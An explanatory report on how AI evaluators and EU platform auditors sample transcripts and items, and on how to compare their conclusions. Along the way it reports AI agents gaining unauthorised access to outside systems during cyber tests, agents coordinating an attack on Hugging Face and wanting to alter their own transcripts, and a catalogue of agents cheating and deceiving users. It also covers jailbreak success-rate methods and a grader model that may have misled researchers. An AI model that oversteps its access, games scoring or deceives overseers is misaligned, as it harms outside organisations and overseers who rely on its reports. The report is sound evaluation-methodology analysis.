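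METR calls its AI graders "often-unreliable" and says human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of their errors. One grader missed a large amount of data when drafting a graph. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. The researchers could correct that number by checking the ten cases by hand, but they had no comparable check on the passages the searches hadn't flagged. Checking a random sample of those would have given some idea of how much the graders missed.

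The figures also depended on how the researchers phrased the question. In the final search, at least 20 per cent of agents clearly expressed interest in altering their transcripts. Earlier estimates with looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of interfering with the scoring, were around 50 per cent.

GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice of grader because it was also one of the two models under investigation. It produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the larger set, and an unreleased research model produced the other 1,074. The researchers noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. A model from another company would have been safer in this respect, though OpenAI might have objected to sending confidential transcripts to a competitor.

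The researchers found a good way to check one part of the graders' work. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers reconstructed them. When they tested this on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but known times tend to occur close together, where reconstruction is easiest. Thousands more of these easy cases would not have exposed errors in harder ones, so the researchers asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 sampled actions, ten of which fell between known times. The reconstructed times were accurate to within a few minutes.

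### A search that missed a group of transcripts

Anthropic's investigation of its own models initially missed an incident because its sampling frame was incomplete. In July 2026, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff had searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which they believed Claude could have reached the internet, but had left out a set from tests that also had internet access. They noticed the gap in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in the missing set.

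Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Random sampling would have been an impractical way to find these incidents. If each incident occupied one transcript, each random draw from the 481 million would have had about a 1 in 120 million chance of finding one. A sample of the 472 million transcripts that the first scan cleared could not have ruled out a few more incidents either. Even if 3,000 sampled transcripts had all been clean, the upper limit on the number containing incidents would still have been about 472,000. For incidents this rare, the auditor's best protection is to question how the company decided where to search. Anthropic found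 its own mistake, but apparently only because an outsider had asked for the transcripts.

### METR's assessments of AI companies

In other work, METR has relied less on transcripts and more on what companies told it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR also ran its own evaluations of the models and drew on public sources.

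METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them hard to shut down. This conclusion doesn't require a success rate, since one convincing success can show that an agent has a dangerous ability. It's harder to judge whether a company's safeguards would work, and METR relied partly on the company's description of them.

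The companies also influenced what the public could learn. Each could redact non-public information and, until it approved the release of its information, could leave the project without public notice. METR objected to redactions only when it thought they mattered significantly, and it says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor especially relevant. It says it made some of these choices because it needed good relations with the companies. The right to leave unannounced creates a sampling problem, because readers can't tell whether a company with worse results dropped out.

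For the same project, METR collected incidents in which AI agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44, from three sources:

| Source | Incidents | How METR selected them |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own evaluations | 18 | The most interesting from a "quick and ad-hoc review"; METR had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating |
| Public documents | 24 | An AI agent searched for incidents; METR included every one with enough detail |
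| Companies in the assessment | 2 | The companies shared them anonymously |

Twenty-one of the 24 public incidents came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may publish more about what goes wrong, and a company that published nothing would have no public incidents, so these counts don't show whose models misbehave more often.

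The catalogue contains no case in which an agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from its logs, and METR infers that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. That holds for those 44, but an agent that had erased the evidence would have been much less likely to appear in the catalogue. METR acknowledges that companies may have failed to catch or report much more severe incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the severity of every incident, including seven from the material on Opus 4.7 itself.

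METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, and its *Updates* page lists five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. For the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the risk report and some other materials. METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

The two most recent reviews cover different sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and METR had very different access for each. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Anthropic had in effect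 chosen the reviewers' evidence, so they could check whether the argument followed from that evidence but not whether transcripts outside the report would have weakened it.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data that Anthropic shared. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed an early-warning threshold by then. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether they mattered to its findings.

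Comparing these two reviews would not be a fair way to measure the value of better access, because they covered different questions. For a fairer test, METR could review one section using only the company's report, write down its conclusions, and then check whether the extra data changed them. The three visits to OpenAI came close to this, because the researchers submitted a draft after each one.

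### Percentages without a population

Readers could mistake several figures in these investigations for general rates of misbehaviour. Another comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which discusses a cybersecurity test that UK AISI ran on Claude Mythos 5. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people or organisations.

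| Figure | What it describes | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30% of attempts refused | B4's 710 attempts at UK AISI's tasks | How often B4 refuses other requests |
| 21% of runs with unsanctioned actions (9 of 43) | Mythos 5 in one test, with internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off | How often Mythos 5 does this in ordinary use |
| About 58% of agents in the attack (700 of 1,200) | Agents that used the message board | How many agents would have joined if all had found the board |
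| 57% of incidents with both overreach and deception (25 of 44) | Incidents in METR's catalogue | How common this is among incidents that nobody noticed or published |

The figures for B4 and Mythos 5 come from complete sets of test runs, so they have no sampling error as descriptions of those runs. For Mythos 5, nine in 43 is consistent with a rate of about 10 to 36 per cent over many repeats of the same UK AISI test, assuming the runs are independent. More runs would narrow that range, but it would still describe a test with unusual permissions.

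The share of agents that attacked Hugging Face depends even more on which agents are counted. About 58 per cent of all the agents that used the board took part. Among the 533 that had been active on it for at least four hours when the attack began, the share was over 90 per cent. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the whole test. If it launched 30,000, about 2 per cent took part. That 2 per cent figure would be a poor measure of agents' willingness to attack, since most of them may never have seen the board.

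Even so, the investigators established important findings without estimating a general rate. B4's refusals were enough to undermine a claim about its abilities. The Hugging Face investigation found that agents meant to work alone could cooperate on a large scale, and the transcripts offered evidence of why they did so. Unusual cases are therefore worth investigating closely, even when their frequency is unknown.

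To estimate how often OpenAI's agents exceeded their instructions, the researchers would have needed to draw a random sample from a list of every run in the test, including runs in which the agents never used the message board. With a sample of 300 runs, they could have estimated the share to within about six percentage points. That estimate would have applied only to one cybersecurity test in one week of July. To estimate a rate across OpenAI's products, they would have needed a list that covered runs from those products too.

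## How accounting firms and platform auditors have sampled

AI evaluators such as METR and UK AISI had to improvise methods for choosing transcripts. Accounting firms have had sampling standards for decades, and they now carry out most of the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires of large online platforms. The standards let the auditor set the tolerable deviation rate and the confidence level, so the number of items staff test depends largely on each firm's own policy.

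### Six accounting firms

Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, sent open-ended questions to the national offices of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) and two other international firms, and the leading sampling expert at each firm answered. The researchers identify the firms only by number and list the inputs each typically uses for tests of controls. The last column below shows the binomial formula's result for those inputs.

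| Firm | Confidence | Expected deviations | Tolerable rate | Resulting sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60–90% | 0 | 10% | 9–22 |
| 2 | 90% | 0 | 10% | 22 |
| 3 | 90% | 0 | 6–9.5% | 24–38 |
| 4 | 90–95% | 0 | 5–10% | 22–59 |
| 5 | No figures given | | | |
| 6 | 90–95% | 0–1 | 6–10% | 22–78 |

Christensen and colleagues give the range of sample sizes as 22 to 59 items. They leave out firm 1's lowest confidence levels, which the firm may use only when it isn't also giving an opinion on the client's controls, and firm 6's plans that allow for a deviation. With those included, the largest sample is almost nine times the smallest.

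Some of this variation is reasonable, and the researchers say that comparing sample sizes is incomplete without considering the firms' other procedures. But four of the six firms use the same policy for testing controls at public and private clients, even though the risks are quite different, so much of the variation probably comes from the firms' own policies. Three of the six sample statistically when they test controls. The researchers contrast this split with earlier decades, when nearly all the large firms took the same approach, whether statistical or not.

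The firms often use samples to test controls that people carry out, but less often to test automated ones. This makes sense for ordinary software, since a program that correctly blocks one unapproved payment will normally block the next. Sampling automated controls less often would be a mistake in AI audits, because a language model that monitors an agent is an automated control that can give different verdicts on very similar sessions.

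Five of the six firms let their auditors pick items by hand when testing controls, and only one of those five requires a larger sample when they do. These policies are surprisingly lenient, given how poorly people picked items by hand in experiments.

The firms also disagree about what to do when a sample contains a deviation. Two said the auditor can double the sample and still rely on the control if no more deviations turn up. If a firm starts with 22 items and the control has a 10 per cent deviation rate, this raises the risk of passing the control from just under 10 per cent to about 12 per cent. Another firm expects that a larger sample would contain further deviations, so it usually changes its other tests instead of extending the sample.

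In tests of details, where auditors check amounts of money, they typically use confidence levels from 30 to about 95 per cent. The firm that goes down to 30 per cent does so only when it considers the risk of error low and its other procedures effective, which is in line with the PCAOB's formula. An AI auditor could rarely meet those conditions.

Firms also differ on whether auditors may dismiss an error in a sample as an anomaly, meaning that it is unrepresentative of the other items. One firm forbids this. At another, auditors do it in less than half of the tests of details that use sampling, which could still be far more often than ISA 530 allows, and they don't have to consult anyone outside their team.

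### What inspectors changed

The PCAOB also inspects audits, and it has criticised how firms use samples in areas such as revenue. Most of the firms in the survey now sample more when they test revenue. On audits under PCAOB standards, one firm requires staff to test a sample of at least 25 individual revenue transactions. Another strongly encourages such tests, while a third still doesn't typically sample income-statement accounts.

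Christensen and colleagues think inspections prompted the increase in sample sizes. If so, inspectors brought about an increase that the standards had not, since the standards set no minimum. The survey can't show whether auditors found more errors with the larger samples.

Larger samples also don't help auditors who misinterpret the results. The PCAOB's report on its inspections from 2004 to 2007 found that audit teams struggled with errors they discovered in samples, and the experts in the survey still called this one of the biggest problems. One said teams sometimes ignore a small error in the sample without realising it could imply a material error in the whole population. Another said most auditors can't recalculate the projected error by hand.

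The survey is more than ten years old, and it records what national experts said about their firms' policies, not what audit teams did.

### EY's rule for online platforms

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* Of the three, EY disclosed the most specific sampling rule. It appears in Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024), which covers August 2023 to May 2024:

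- When EY relies on several controls, or has other evidence as well, it tests at least 25 items from a population of more than 250 and at least 5 from a population of fewer than 25.
- When it has only one control to test, or tests compliance directly without relying on controls, it either expands the sample, for example to 60, or carries out additional procedures.
- If a sample of 25 contains one exception that EY considers random, it tests at least 15 more items.
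- If it considers the exception systematic, it doesn't extend the sample and records non-compliance.

EY doesn't explain where these numbers come from, but they closely match the AICPA's. At 90 per cent confidence and a tolerable rate of 10 per cent, an auditor needs 22 items with no deviations or 38 with one, which round up to 25 and 40. The 60 is presumably rounded up from the familiar 59 for 95 per cent confidence and a 5 per cent tolerable rate. EY seems to have applied its ordinary accounting practice to YouTube.

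The smaller samples are poorly suited to EY's own materiality threshold. In the YouTube audit, EY normally treats an error rate above 5 per cent as material, as it does a control that worked for less than 95 per cent of the period. Assuming that EY accepts one exception in 25 if the next 15 items are clean, a control that failed 5 per cent of the time would have about a 45 per cent chance of passing. EY would presumably reply that it never relies on the 25 items alone, which is fair if the other evidence is good. But the additional procedures that can replace a sample of 60 may include "specific representations from management", and a company's assurance that it complied is a poor substitute for testing 35 more items.

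Small populations get even less testing. In other first-round reports, Sekwenz and colleagues found that EY sampled 10 per cent of any population below 250, with a minimum of five items. For a population of 100, EY would therefore test ten items, but an auditor would need to test 20 to meet the same standard of 90 per cent confidence and a 10 per cent tolerable rate.

EY calls its method attribute sampling and describes the result as a "qualitative statistical sample". In explaining the method, EY doesn't give a confidence level or say how staff picked the items. Sekwenz and colleagues call the samples random, but they added that word themselves when quoting EY. Without random selection, the samples wouldn't count as statistical under ISA 530.

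### The other first-round auditors

The European Commission hoped that published audits would "offer a comparative basis for public scrutiny", but readers can't compare the samples very well because most of the other auditors disclosed less than EY did. The table is based on the comparison by Sekwenz and colleagues.

| Auditor | Audited services | Sampling method disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| EY | Apple's App Store, Google's services, Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Snapchat | Attribute sampling with stated minimum sizes |
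| KPMG | AliExpress, Amazon, TikTok | Mostly random samples, larger where the risk attached to a control is higher |
| Deloitte | Booking.com, LinkedIn, Microsoft Bing, Zalando | Statistical and nonstatistical samples |
| Holistic AI | Wikipedia | Nonstatistical methods, with no statistical data |
| FTI Consulting | X | Random samples, including test messages |

Deloitte said it used mathematical models to set sample sizes but didn't say which ones. For some audits, it listed sensible inputs, including population size, the risk that a control fails and the tolerable deviation rate. But its auditors set the tolerable rate by judgement, and Deloitte didn't explain in its reports when they chose a nonstatistical sample. Readers therefore can't reconstruct Deloitte's sample sizes as they can EY's.

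For Zalando, an online fashion retailer, Deloitte tested 16 notices against a 30-day benchmark for replies. That is fewer than EY's 25, but EY would also have taken 16 from a population of 160, and a retailer may receive far fewer notices than a video platform. Readers need the population sizes as well as the sample sizes to tell whether two auditors applied different standards.

Sekwenz and colleagues single out the Snapchat audit for clearly stating its 95 and 5 per cent thresholds. EY used the same thresholds for YouTube, so they are probably the firm's standard wording rather than specific to Snapchat.

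Some platforms have described their own sampling in more detail than their auditors have. Snapchat takes a random sample of content every day to estimate how much of it breaks the law or the company's rules, and states a margin of error of 5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If that means five percentage points, a sample of about 385 items is enough, whatever the true rate. YouTube has people review random samples to find violations its automated systems missed, but doesn't give the sample size. Auditors could use such programmes by checking how the company drew the sample and having their own staff review part of it again.

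### One obligation, three kinds of test

Sample size often mattered less than what the auditors did with each item. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors tested the same legal obligations in four first-round reports: EY's on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG's on TikTok. One of these obligations is to let users choose among a platform's available options for recommending content.

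On YouTube, EY changed the settings and inspected the recommendations before and after. On Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that users could find and change the setting. A setting that did nothing could have passed the Facebook and Instagram test, but probably not the YouTube one. On TikTok, KPMG tried to establish whether the setting had worked throughout the period. It said it couldn't because it didn't have enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender systems.

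KPMG gave TikTok a negative conclusion, while EY gave positive ones to the platforms it audited. Solarova and colleagues see a pattern in which auditors who admit the limits of their evidence reach negative conclusions and auditors who make unsupported claims reach positive ones. Four reports from two firms are too few to establish that, and TikTok may have kept worse records than the others. Still, KPMG applied a harder test by checking ten months instead of one day. If readers compare only the conclusions, companies have a reason to prefer an auditor who checks a single day.

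How auditors define a deviation can also make the sample almost irrelevant. The DSA bans advertising based on profiling to users whom a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. For Facebook and Instagram, the auditors took this to mean the age that users state. Even an auditor who checked 10,000 accounts on that basis would not record a deviation if a 13-year-old who had claimed to be 20 was shown such ads. For YouTube, EY said it had validated "with reasonable accuracy" that the platform distinguishes minors from adults, but the published report gives no accuracy figure.

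The platform being audited often supplies the definitions used in the audit. EY states in the YouTube report that its professional standards prohibit it from developing its own criteria, so it assesses whether the company's benchmarks are reasonable and then tests against them. If the benchmarks are inadequate, EY can recommend better ones or decline to reach a positive conclusion. EY also examined parts of YouTube's algorithmic systems but gives no assurance about their design or operation. An AI audit on the same terms could find that a company had followed its procedures without giving any opinion on how its model behaves.

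Solarova and colleagues propose a different kind of audit, in which the auditor simulates users and records how the algorithm responds, so they have some interest in showing the weaknesses of current practice. They acknowledge that their comparison covers only the public versions of the reports, that the confidential annexes may describe the tests in more detail, and that they couldn't verify whether the auditors did what they said they did.

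### The second round

Platforms published their second round of audits in late November and early December 2025, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. EY's sampling rule barely changed. In the Google Play audit published by Google (2025), EY samples 10 per cent of the population, with a maximum of 25 items for populations above 250 occurrences and a minimum of five for those below 50. The rule now covers populations between 25 and 250, for which the YouTube report gave no sample size. The 5 per cent threshold and the examples of 60 items for a single control and 40 after a random exception are unchanged.

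Albert found that only two of the 19 services in both rounds, AliExpress and X, had changed auditors. This makes a general change in sampling practice less likely, though a firm can revise its method while keeping the same clients.

KPMG (2026), itself one of the auditors, reports that outcomes steadily improved, though it counts 19 negative overall opinions, one positive with comments and one positive. A single negative conclusion on any obligation makes the overall opinion negative, so readers can tell little from that opinion about how many problems an auditor found, and nothing about how thoroughly the auditor searched.

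The two audits of X show how much can change with the auditor. FTI Consulting, which isn't an accounting firm, did the first. X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) follows standards from ISACA, a professional body for information-systems auditors, and defines reasonable assurance as "a level of comfort short of a guarantee" that is adequate given the likely benefits. This is much looser than a stated confidence level, but according to Albert, FTI was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions about how a platform assesses and reduces systemic risks. X declined to act on those findings, citing the Commission's own investigation of the same obligations, and then hired the accounting firm BDO for the second round.

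BDO's report, published by X (2025), has an appendix called "Test Procedures and Sampling Methodology". The appendix describes inquiry, observation and inspection, and refers readers to the individual tests for details, but gives no sampling method or sample size.

BDO also applied materiality differently from EY. The DSA requires each platform to name a single point of contact for the authorities. EY applied its usual 95 and 5 per cent thresholds to this obligation at YouTube, while BDO applied no materiality threshold at X because of the nature of the obligation. BDO's choice seems more sensible here, since a platform either has a contact point or doesn't, and an auditor can check this without sampling.

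The bigger difference is that BDO gave no opinion on ten of the 75 requirements it considered, because the Commission had opened formal proceedings on them. It reached a positive conclusion on 51, some with comments. For the other 14, it assessed only the design of X's processes, because no relevant event had occurred during the period. An industry group to which BDO belongs recommends withholding conclusions in many cases where proceedings are open, on the grounds that the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert objects that audits then offer no conclusion where outside scrutiny matters most.

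One of the ten is the duty to handle reports of illegal content in a timely, diligent and objective way. FTI had reached no conclusion on it either, because it couldn't gather enough evidence. After two annual audits by two firms, the public still doesn't know whether X handles reports this way. A random sample of a few hundred reports, with X's responses to them, would provide much of the answer.

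## When two audit conclusions can be compared

Suppose three auditors examine the same AI agent, which oversteps its task in 5 per cent of its sessions. Each draws sessions at random and passes the agent if it oversteps in none of them. The first reads 16 sessions, the number of notices Deloitte tested at Zalando. The second reads 25, EY's usual figure, and the third reads 59. The agent has a 44 per cent chance of passing the first audit, 28 per cent of passing the second and 5 per cent of passing the third. Someone who saw only the verdicts could easily conclude that the auditors disagreed about the agent, when they differed only in how many sessions they read.

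### The operating characteristic curve

The chance of passing also depends on the agent's true deviation rate. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, plots that chance against the rate in a graph called the *operating characteristic (OC) curve*. Manufacturers use these curves to decide how many items to inspect from each batch. In *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk*, the user picks one quality level that the inspection should accept and a worse one that it should reject, then sets a risk of error for each. These two risks correspond to the auditor's risks of underreliance and overreliance, respectively.

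The binomial formula gives every point on the curve. These are the chances of passing under five plans:

| Plan | True rate 1% | True rate 5% | True rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 items, no deviations allowed | 85% | 44% | 19% |
| 25 items, no deviations allowed | 78% | 28% | 7% |
| 59 items, no deviations allowed | 55% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 181 items, four deviations allowed | 96% | 5% | under 0.01% |
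| 25 items, plus 15 more after one deviation | 95% | 45% | 11% |

The plans with 59 and 181 items both test for a 5 per cent rate at 95 per cent confidence, but failing the 181-item plan is stronger evidence of a high rate. An agent with a 5 per cent rate is only about twice as likely as one with a 1 per cent rate to fail the 59-item plan, but about 26 times as likely to fail the 181-item plan.

Comparing two agents is riskier still if their auditors use different plans. Suppose the better agent has a deviation rate of 1 per cent and its auditor reads 59 sessions, while the worse agent has a rate of 5 per cent and its auditor reads 16. The chance that the better agent passes and the worse one fails is only about 31 per cent. There is a 20 per cent chance that the worse agent passes and the better one fails, and a 49 per cent chance that both pass or both fail. If both auditors read 59 sessions,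 the chance that only the worse agent passes falls to about 2 per cent.

Two auditors can follow the same plan and still reach different verdicts. If each reads 25 random sessions from the agent with a 5 per cent rate, they will disagree about 40 per cent of the time.

### Comparing limits instead of verdicts

The three passes give different upper limits on the deviation rate. At 95 per cent confidence, a sample with no deviations gives a limit of about 17 per cent if it has 16 items, 11.3 per cent if it has 25 and 5 per cent if it has 59.

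Readers could still misuse the limits by ranking systems on them. A limit of 17 per cent doesn't show that an agent is worse than one with a limit of 5 per cent, since its auditor may have read fewer sessions. Even with equal samples, a gap between limits can be weak evidence. Suppose one agent has no deviations in 59 sessions and another has three in 59, so that their limits are 5 and 12.6 per cent. If two agents have the same rate and three deviations between them, all three will fall in the same sample about 24 per cent of the time.

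EY's two-stage rule, which adds 15 items after one random exception in 25, needs more care. If the 15 added items have no exceptions, the ordinary formula gives a limit of 11.3 per cent for one exception in 40 items. This is the same limit as for none in 25, so the added items only just make up for the exception.

But the ordinary formula doesn't account for the control's second chance to pass. If a control's true deviation rate is 11.3 per cent, it has a 5 per cent chance of passing at the first stage and a further 2.6 per cent chance at the second, so the total risk is 7.6 per cent. An auditor who needed the second stage should report a limit of 12.7 per cent. Quality engineers call this two-stage method double sampling, and *Lot-by-Lot Acceptance Sampling for Attributes*, another textbook chapter, has a section on it.

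The calculation assumes that EY treats every single exception as random. If EY sometimes judges an exception to be systematic and records non-compliance, fewer bad controls will pass, but nobody can calculate how many fewer without knowing how EY decides.

### Differences that arithmetic can repair

Readers can correct for some differences between audits if the reports include a few more numbers. To correct for other differences, someone has to re-examine the transcripts or draw a new sample.

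| Difference | What it takes to repair it |
|---|---|
| Sample size | The number of items and the number of deviations |
| Confidence level | The same two numbers |
| Mix of groups | Separate results for each group, and an agreed mix |
| Sampling unit | Detailed records of every item |
| Definition of a deviation, or grader | The transcripts, and someone to grade them again |
| Population | A new sample from the part that one audit left out |
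| Undisclosed selection | A new random sample |

A lower confidence level can make a weaker result look stronger. Suppose one auditor reports a rate below 10 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, after 22 clean items, and another reports a rate below 11.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, after 25 clean items. The first limit is lower, but it comes from a smaller sample and would be 12.7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

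The mix of groups matters more, because it can reverse a ranking. Suppose two agents have these deviation rates:

| | Short sessions | Long sessions | Overall, if 80% are short | Overall, if 50% are short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1% | 6% | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| Agent B | 2% | 4% | 2.4% | 3.0% |

Agent A looks safer in a sample with mostly short sessions, and agent B looks safer in an even mix. A reader can recalculate the totals for whichever mix is relevant if both auditors publish separate rates for short and long sessions, but not if they publish only the totals.

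*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports a reversal of this kind. It combined 54 sets of test questions and labelled each question by subject and required skill. On a general-purpose stratified sample, Qwen3-Next-80B came first of 15 models and Qwen3-30B came second. The two swapped places on questions chosen to match the work of an English-language legal chatbot. Neither ranking is wrong, but a law firm would want the one based on the legal chatbot questions.

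The researchers also built 1,000-question tests under four sampling rules, with 100 simulations. A model's average accuracy varied between the rules by 3.4 percentage points in English and 5 points in Korean. These modest shifts might not change the broad order of the models, but they are large enough to matter when two models have similar scores. The study measured accuracy, not safety failures, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a safety audit.

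Reweighting also depends on accurate labels. The researchers labelled the questions with a language model, which got the subject right 87 per cent of the time. An auditor who groups sessions by length or tool access has an easier job, since the logs should record both.

### Differences that need new evidence

The usual score for a method of provoking harmful answers is its attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions that together make it meaningful to compare these rates. The rates have to estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each rate has to be a valid measurement of its quantity. The paper gives the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, a mismatch that recruiting more patients wouldn't fix.

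They found a similar mistake in an earlier study of ways to get round a model's safeguards. That study reported a success rate of 89 per cent for its own method and 31 per cent for a rival. But it generated 392 answers to each harmful request with its own method, compared with one for the rival, and counted a request as a success if the most promising of the 392 was harmful. A request that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

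Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 unaltered requests from another study to an old Llama 2 model, 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one attempt succeeded for 83 per cent of the requests. The other study had reported success rates of 31 per cent for a single attempt and 88 per cent for the best of 17 sophisticated methods. The judges weren't identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of the apparent advantage of those methods may have come from repeated attempts.

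A formula can't convert the average success rate for one attempt into a rate for 50, because the average doesn't show how success is spread across requests. If the average is 20 per cent, every request might work a fifth of the time, and then nearly all of them would succeed within 50 tries. Or a fifth of the requests might always work and the others never, and the rate would stay at 20 per cent. An auditor needs the results for each request to tell which is true. Chouldechova and colleagues say that corrections after the fact are often infeasible unless the researchers kept very detailed logs.

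Populations can differ even when the prompts are the same. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.89. But the perfect scores came entirely from filters that blocked the prompts before they reached the models. A customer who always uses the filtered product may reasonably care only about the 1.00. An auditor can't use that score to learn what the model does when a harmful prompt gets past the filter, and reweighting won't help, because the test contains no answers from either model.

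Changing the grader can also reverse a ranking. In the deception audit by Fogliato and colleagues, GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.7 by 82 to 64 per cent when GPT-5.5 was the grader, but Opus 4.7 led by 97 to 80 per cent when it was the grader. A third model could regrade both sets of transcripts, but that would add a third standard for what counts as deception.

Checking that a grader is equally accurate on both systems isn't enough, because it can still make different kinds of errors on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time, and the grader grades 80 per cent of each system's answers correctly. If it tends to raise false alarms about one system and miss failures in the other, it can report failure rates of 60 and 46 per cent.

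There is evidence that large differences survive such choices. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models using 12 different wordings of the grader's instructions. The average agreement between rankings was 0.89 on Kendall's tau, where 1 means an identical order. This means that the rankings from two wordings differed, on average, in the order of fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models. The safest and least safe models stayed in place, and most reversals were among models in the middle. The measured rates of harmful answers were much less stable. For requests involving copyright, they varied by almost 40 percentage points depending on the wording.

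Fogliato and colleagues sensibly conclude that a gap between two systems probably shouldn't decide a release if it is smaller than the shift that reasonable changes to the method would cause. Even with the method fixed, three reruns of their audit with fresh conversations gave compliance rates from 82 to 87 per cent, so they treat differences of less than five percentage points as noise.

Selection can skew a comparison even when researchers are open about it. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) evaluated models for clinical use. Medical specialties chose the models that suited their own work, and some models got complex cases more often than others. The paper warns that its ranking partly reflects which cases each model got. When auditors don't disclose how they chose the items, readers can't tell that there is a problem.

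### What developers and evaluators disclose

Readers need the counts before they can repair anything, and developers don't always supply them. Singh looked for one reported result of zero, or close to it, from each of eight AI developers, in documents from January 2025 to August 2026. Three of the selected claims included a count. The last column shows the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence that a reader would get by treating each count as a simple random sample:

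| Developer and model | Result | What the count refers to | Naive limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3-mini | 0 of 10 | Attempts at a single task | 26% |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 | Reverse-engineering challenges, each with 30 attempts | 53% |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 | Hacking challenges, each with 5 to 30 attempts | 21% |

Ranking the models by these limits would be a mistake because the limits measure different things. OpenAI's figure concerns the chance that another attempt at the same task succeeds, and the other two concern the share of challenges that a model can solve given many attempts. If Anthropic's four challenges had 30 independent attempts each, the model failed 120 times, which puts its average success rate per attempt on those four challenges below 2.5 per cent. That limit is much lower than 53 per cent, but it is little evidence of how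 the model would do on a fifth challenge.

In four more cases, the selected claim had no denominator. Amazon reported that Nova Premier was within its safety thresholds, xAI that Grok 4 was below professional capability, and Meta that Llama 4 enabled no plausible catastrophic risk. Microsoft reported a 0 per cent self-harm defect rate for Phi-4-Mini, without saying how many tests it ran or how it rounded. Four failures in 1,000 tests would round to 0 per cent. For the eighth developer, Mistral, Singh found no qualifying document among 50 news posts.

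Singh notes that the review picked one claim per developer and deliberately looked for zeros, so it can't show how common zeros are. A developer that left out the denominator in one place may have given it elsewhere. All seven documents also date from 2025, which is a long time ago for this field.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a broader review, found that evaluators mostly describe their tests but say much less about the circumstances. It scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, some by developers and some by outside organisations. For each of nine kinds of information, a report received 0 points if the information was missing, 1 for minimal coverage and 2 for comprehensive coverage. The average score was 0.86.

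| Information | Reports that gave it |
|---|---|
| Limitations of the evaluation | 18 of 20 |
| Assumptions behind it | 12 of 20 |
| Evaluators' access and resources | 7 of 20 |
| How the evaluators were chosen, conflicts of interest or contracts | 3 of 20 |
| When the results would become obsolete | 0 of 20 |

Even the three reports in the fourth row tended to discuss the people hired for human comparison tests rather than the core evaluation team. The last row matters because fine-tuning a model or adding a filter can make an old result irrelevant. A reader who compares one company's results from March with another's from October needs to know whether the first company has changed its product since then.

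Reports from the same company also varied a lot. Four Google DeepMind documents had average scores from 0.56 to 1.44, so a reader would struggle to compare that company's models with each other, let alone with a competitor's. The rules in force did little to help, since only eight of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined called for disclosure about the integrity of the process, and only two called for disclosure about access and resources.

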